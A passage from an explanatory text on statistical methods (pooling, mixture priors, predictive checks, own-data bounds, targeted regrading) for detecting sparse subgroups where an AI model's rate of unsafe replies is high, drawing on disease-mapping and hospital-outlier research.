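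Thomas Louis wrote about estimating a whole population of values in 1984. *Constrained* estimates, later named after him and Malay Ghosh, stretch posterior means until their spread matches the expected spread of the true values. *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* (Shen and Louis, 1998) distinguishes three goals: an accurate value for each group, an accurate ranking, and an accurate distribution of values across groups. Posterior means are best for the first but can do badly on the other two, and no single set of estimates is best for all three. Shen and Louis propose a compromise that optimises the distribution and the ranks first. Lockwood's *triple_goal* documents free software for both the constrained and the triple-goal estimates.

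Stretching the estimates would help only a little in finding the dangerous cell. With the weight of 0.07, stretching multiplies each estimate's distance from the mean by about 3.8, so the dangerous cell's estimate rises from 0.23% to 0.60%. Among cells of equal size, stretching leaves the ranking unchanged, much as unwinding did for seats in the British forecasts. The stretched estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of true rates, which is wrong here. *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* warns that triple-goal estimates are more sensitive than posterior means to this mistake, and tests more flexible distributions as a remedy.

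### Raised risks on disease maps

Epidemiologists have measured how often pooling hides a small area with a high rate. Their maps show each area's *relative risk*, the number of cases divided by the number expected from the population's age and sex. Raw ratios are very noisy in small areas, so their models pool each area with its neighbours and the whole map.

In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) simulated disease in the 532 wards of Yorkshire, which have about 5,000 inhabitants each. They based the expected counts on prostate cancer in men aged 45 to 64. In one set of simulations, they raised the relative risk in five isolated wards and left it at 1 everywhere else. They varied the size of the increase and the number of expected cases, and repeated each simulation 100 times.

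Smoothing removed false patterns very well, but it also removed much of the real increase. In one example, the raw ratios for ordinary wards ran from 0 to 11, while nearly all the smoothed estimates lay between 0.9 and 1.1.

Richardson and colleagues therefore interpreted the same results in a second way. With the standard model, they flagged a ward if the posterior probability of a relative risk above 1 was more than 80%. They also tested a mixture model, which sorts wards into a variable number of risk classes, and flagged a ward if the probability of a relative risk above 1.5 was more than 5%. The table gives the results for one of the isolated wards at three levels of expected cases.

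| Expected cases | True relative risk | Standard model: average estimate | Flagged | Mixture model: average estimate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 8% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5.4 | 2 | 1.05 | 30% | 1.03 | 2% |
| 5.4 | 3 | 1.31 | 74% | 1.57 | 51% |
| 21.5 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 22% | 1.01 | 0% |
| 21.5 | 2 | 1.12 | 76% | 1.42 | 67% |
| 21.5 | 3 | 1.86 | 100% | 2.91 | 99% |
| 53.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 66% | 1.04 | 10% |
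| 53.7 | 2 | 1.33 | 100% | 1.87 | 98% |
| 53.7 | 3 | 2.35 | 100% | 3.02 | 100% |

When a ward has 21.5 expected cases and a doubled risk, the standard estimate averages only 1.12, too small an increase to notice on a map. The posterior probability still flags the ward three times out of four, so an analyst who publishes only posterior means misses much of what the model could detect.

The method still fails where data are very thin. In a ward with 0.84 expected cases, the standard model flagged a threefold risk only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which it wrongly flagged ordinary wards. Detection improved when several neighbouring wards shared the raised risk. With about 22 expected cases per ward, the model flagged a doubled risk 97% of the time in a cluster of four wards. Similarly, a fault that affects every task in a language should be easier to find than one confined to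 a single task.

Richardson and colleagues welcome this caution because they want to avoid false alarms. They also concede that most environmental risks are small and that these methods are "seriously underpowered to detect them". The assistant's dangerous cell has far fewer expected failures than their wards, at 0.15, but its relative risk of 20 is much larger than any they simulated.

### False alarms without pooling

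Dropping the pooling would make the search harder. Suppose there are five graded conversations in each of 40,000 cells, 200,000 in all, and every cell has a true failure rate of 0.1%. About 200 cells will have a failure by chance, each with a direct estimate of 20%. If the dangerous cell were added with its 150 conversations, its direct estimate of 2% would rank below all of them.

Ranking the cells by the 95% lower bound from each cell's own data would still put the false alarms ahead of the dangerous cell, because the bound is 1.0% for one failure in five conversations but only 0.5% for three failures in 150. With pooling, the posterior mean is 0.15% for one failure in five and 0.23% for three in 150. This moves the dangerous cell ahead of the 200 false alarms, to about the right rank, although its estimated rate is far too low.

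Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, make the general case for pooling. Analysts who compare many groups usually guard against false alarms by widening each interval and leaving the estimates where they are. A multilevel model instead moves the estimates towards each other. It makes the standardised difference between two groups smaller by the factor

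$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the sampling error of each group's estimate and $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the true values. When the groups barely differ, the factor is close to zero and few differences look significant. When they differ a lot, it is close to 1 and the model makes almost no correction. Gelman and colleagues found that for average mathematics scores in American states, which really do differ, the multilevel model supported more confident comparisons than a standard correction did.

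Gelman and colleagues also simulated eight schools whose coaching courses had slightly different effects, and compared all 28 pairs of schools. Without pooling, 7% of the comparisons were statistically significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of these simulations. With pooling, 0.5% of comparisons were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. When the true effects varied twice as much, 12% of comparisons were significant without pooling, and 86% of those had the right sign. With pooling, 3% were significant, and 96% of those had the right sign. Gelman and colleagues accept that pooling, though more reliable, lets the analyst be confident about fewer differences.

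This simulation is persuasive evidence that unpooled comparisons mislead, but it doesn't show whether pooling can find a dangerous cell. The simulated effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed, so no school was an extreme outlier. A model tells noise from real differences well when its prior describes those differences correctly. Gelman and colleagues also say that an analyst with reason to expect a higher value in one group should put that information in the model.

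"Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons" accepts that other methods may suit genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes and expect only a few real effects. The search for dangerous cells looks more like that problem than like the paper's example of eight similar schools, so it needs a prior under which most cells are ordinary and a few are very different.

### A prior with room for dangerous cells

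The drug-safety tables used such a prior, with an ordinary group and a high group. For the assistant, suppose that 99% of cells follow the old prior and 1% follow a gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 50, which has a mean of 2%. The probability of exactly three failures in 150 conversations is 0.12% in the ordinary group and 10.5% in the high group. The cell's probability of belonging to the high group is therefore

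$$\frac{0.01\times10.5\%}{0.01\times10.5\%+0.99\times0.12\%}\approx48\%$$

The cell's posterior mean is 2% if it belongs to the high group and 0.23% if it doesn't, which averages to about 1.1%. The probability of a failure rate above 1% rises from 5 in a million to about 41%. With the costs given earlier, the company should clearly investigate.

The false alarms stay lower in the ranking. A cell with one failure in five conversations has a 14% chance of belonging to the high group, and its estimate rises from 0.15% to 0.65%.

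The result depends on the assumed size of the high group, as the table shows for the cell with three failures.

| Share of cells in the high group | Probability that this cell is one of them | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 48% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 83% | 1.7% |

The company's data give little evidence about which share is right. With five conversations in every cell, the analyst would expect about four cells with two or more failures if the high group is 1% of cells, one if it is 0.1%, and slightly fewer than one if it doesn't exist. Since the choice is mostly a judgment, it makes sense to try several shares and investigate any cell that looks dangerous under at least one plausible share. Even the lowest probability in the table is well above the 2% at which checking becomes worthwhile.

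The mixture barely changes the estimate for the cell with no failures. The cell's probability of belonging to the high group falls from 1% to 0.3%, and its 95% upper bound remains 0.22%.

The disease maps also show that a mixture model can miss a moderate risk more often than ordinary pooling does. With 5.4 expected cases and a doubled risk, the mixture model flagged the ward 2% of the time, compared with 30% for the standard model. Richardson and colleagues describe the mixture's behaviour as all-or-none, because it estimates the risk well if there is enough evidence to put a ward in a high-risk class but otherwise leaves the ward in the background class. They also tried replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, which made little difference. The assistant's mixture works because three failures are enough to reveal an increase as large as twentyfold.

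### Predicting which thin cells are dangerous

A cell-level predictor can help even before a cell's first failure. Medicare's estimates for small hospitals improved once the model used the number of patients, and an analyst could likewise include each cell's share of traffic. Suppose that, with this predictor, the model estimates that thinly used cells fail 0.5% of the time on average. If the relative spread stays the same, the prior for such a cell has parameters 2 and 400.

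| | Prior mean 0.1% | Prior mean 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures in 150: estimated rate | 0.23% | 0.9% |
| Three failures in 150: probability of a rate above 1% | 0.0005% | 36% |
| No failures in 150: 95% upper bound | 0.22% | 0.86% |

As with the small hospitals, the analyst can estimate the relation by combining thin cells. For example, 2,000 cells with five graded conversations each should have about 10 failures in total if the failure rate is 0.1%, and about 50 if it is 0.5%.

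Language may be a more useful predictor than traffic alone. A company can test whether its assistant fails more often in less-used languages by asking it the same safety questions, translated into each language. Suppose it gives unsafe answers to 10% of 500 difficult questions in English and 25% in Swahili. The standard errors are about 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points, so the difference is clear. Live traffic might contain only a few Swahili failures. Poor translations or a judge that misreads Swahili could cause part of the difference, so Swahili speakers should check a sample of the questions and grades.

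The test's questions are deliberately difficult, so its scores don't give the failure rate in ordinary use. The regression has to use data from the more common languages to estimate how test scores relate to that rate. This approach will also miss a cell that is dangerous for a reason unrelated to language or traffic, such as a wrong dosage that the assistant repeats to one kind of user.

### Checking whether a count fits the model

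In *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model* (2011), Jones and Spiegelhalter examined how to find unusual hospitals and other health services with a multilevel model. They separate *extremes*, high values that the model allows for, from *outliers*, which don't seem to belong to the assumed distribution. They criticise researchers who call a hospital unusual just because it is probably above average. If some variation is normal, many ordinary hospitals are above average, and a large enough hospital will almost always differ clearly from the mean.

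To find extreme cells, it is more useful to compare each cell's failure rate with a level that matters in itself, such as 1%, than with the average. Under the original prior, the dangerous cell has a 93% posterior probability of being above average, so a comparison with the average would flag it, but would also flag a very large cell with a true rate of 0.12%. But under the same prior, the comparison with 1% misses the dangerous cell completely.

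Finding outliers requires a different calculation, a *predictive check*, which gives the probability that a cell from the assumed distribution would produce a count at least as high as the one observed. For a gamma prior and Poisson counts, this probability comes from the negative binomial distribution. With the original prior, the probability of three or more failures in 150 conversations is about 0.13%. This cell is therefore a poor fit to the same prior that gave a 5-in-a-million chance of a rate above 1%.

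The table applies this check to 500 invented cells with 150 conversations each, five of which have a true failure rate of 2%.

| Investigate cells with at least | Dangerous cells flagged, on average | Ordinary cells flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 4.0 of 5 | 6.9 of 495 |
| Three failures | 2.9 of 5 | 0.6 of 495 |

Requiring only two failures finds one more dangerous cell but adds about six investigations. That is worthwhile if an investigation means grading a few hundred conversations, but it would be less so if the company published a list of unsafe uses. Jones and Spiegelhalter make the same point about hospitals, where wrongly labelling one as poor could have serious consequences. They advise controlling the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. Here that share is about 63% in the first row and 18% in the second.

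They also warn that if an analyst estimates the spread of ordinary rates from data that include several dangerous cells, the estimated spread grows and those cells look less unusual. They recommend pulling the most extreme values closer to the rest before estimating the spread.

How much the choice of method matters depends on how much the groups really differ. Jones and Spiegelhalter looked at deaths after heart surgery in 37 New York hospitals, where careful adjustment for patients' risks left little real variation. One hospital fell outside the stricter limits on the outlier check, but not on the comparison with the average. Hospital infections in 163 English health trusts varied much more, and there the comparison with the average flagged many trusts, while the outlier check accepted the vast majority.

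### Bounds from a cell's own data

A company can also print each cell's own 95% upper bound beside the pooled one, so that readers can see whether the reassurance comes from the cell's own data or from pooling. The pooled figures in this table use the original prior.

| Failures and conversations | Direct estimate | Own upper bound | Pooled estimate | Pooled upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 45% | 0.10% | 0.24% |
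| 1 of 5 | 20% | 66% | 0.15% | 0.31% |
| 0 of 150 | 0% | 2.0% | 0.09% | 0.22% |
| 3 of 150 | 2% | 5.1% | 0.23% | 0.43% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.09% |

In the last row, the two bounds nearly agree, so anyone who doubts the prior can still accept the result. In the other rows, the claim that the cell is safe depends on its resemblance to other cells. With three failures in 150 conversations, even the pooled upper bound is less than a quarter of the true rate.

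These bounds can't serve as alarms, because most of the 40,000 cells have about five graded conversations and an upper bound of around 45%, even though nearly all of them are safe. They are more useful for deciding what the company may claim. For example, it could refuse to describe the assistant as tested for medical use in a language until the upper bound from that language's own medical conversations is below 1%. This takes 299 conversations if none of them fail.

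### Reading failures and grading more conversations

The sample contains only about 200 failures, so people can read every severe one. A count of three doesn't show whether the failures have anything in common. A reader might find that all three replies gave the same wrong dose of a medicine, which would be much stronger evidence of a fault than the count alone. The reader could then search the logs for other conversations about that medicine, including those in cells where the sample contained no failures.

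Reading can't uncover failures that the sample missed. A cell with a true failure rate of 2% and five graded conversations shows no failures 90% of the time. If 400 of the 40,000 cells were like this, about 360 of them would show no failures.

Finding those cells takes more grading, which the company can't do everywhere. Grading 300 conversations in each of 40,000 cells would take 12 million grades, 60 times the original sample. The company can start with cells that have an unusual count or a worrying predictor, or where a failure could do especially serious harm. It can also sample whole groups of thin cells, such as all medical conversations in the ten least-used languages, and divide a group only if its combined rate is high.

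If the company grades 300 new conversations from the dangerous cell and the true failure rate is 2%, it should find about six failures, with a 98% chance of finding at least two. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding at least two is only 4%, so the new sample separates the two possibilities well. It also gives a fairer direct estimate than the first sample, because the company picked the cell for its high first count, and counts picked for being high tend to overstate the true rate.

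If the new sample does contain six failures, its observed failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Adding them to the first three gives nine failures in 450 conversations. Under the mixture prior, the probability that the cell belongs to the high group rises from 48% to 99.6%, and its estimated failure rate is 2.0%. Under the original prior, the estimate is still only 11 / 2,450, or 0.45%. More data eventually correct a bad prior, but with the original prior it would take about 2,000 conversations from the cell before its own data had half the weight in the estimate.

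When the company grades some cells more heavily, it must weight them back to their real share of traffic before calculating the overall rate. A thin cell may have fewer than 300 real conversations, in which case testers can write realistic questions for it, though real users may ask different ones.

### Measuring a rare failure directly

People who already know which failure they are looking for may be able to estimate its rate without waiting for it to occur in ordinary samples. The ALE method, which Reichherzer and colleagues published in October 2026, measures a failure under controlled conditions that make it more common, then extrapolates to the model's normal behaviour. It needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, so it suits developers and people testing openly available models.

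In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues had counted directly. The method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled replies, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. On longer pieces of code, its two worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. An error of a factor of three is small enough to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 0.1%, though it would be a poor result for an election poll.

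The evidence so far comes from one small open model that wrote short pieces of code in response to fixed requests. ALE estimates how often a known failure follows a particular request, but a cell contains many different requests and perhaps failures nobody has thought of. A company could use a method like this on typical questions from a suspicious cell, but it would still need real conversations to learn what people in that cell ask.
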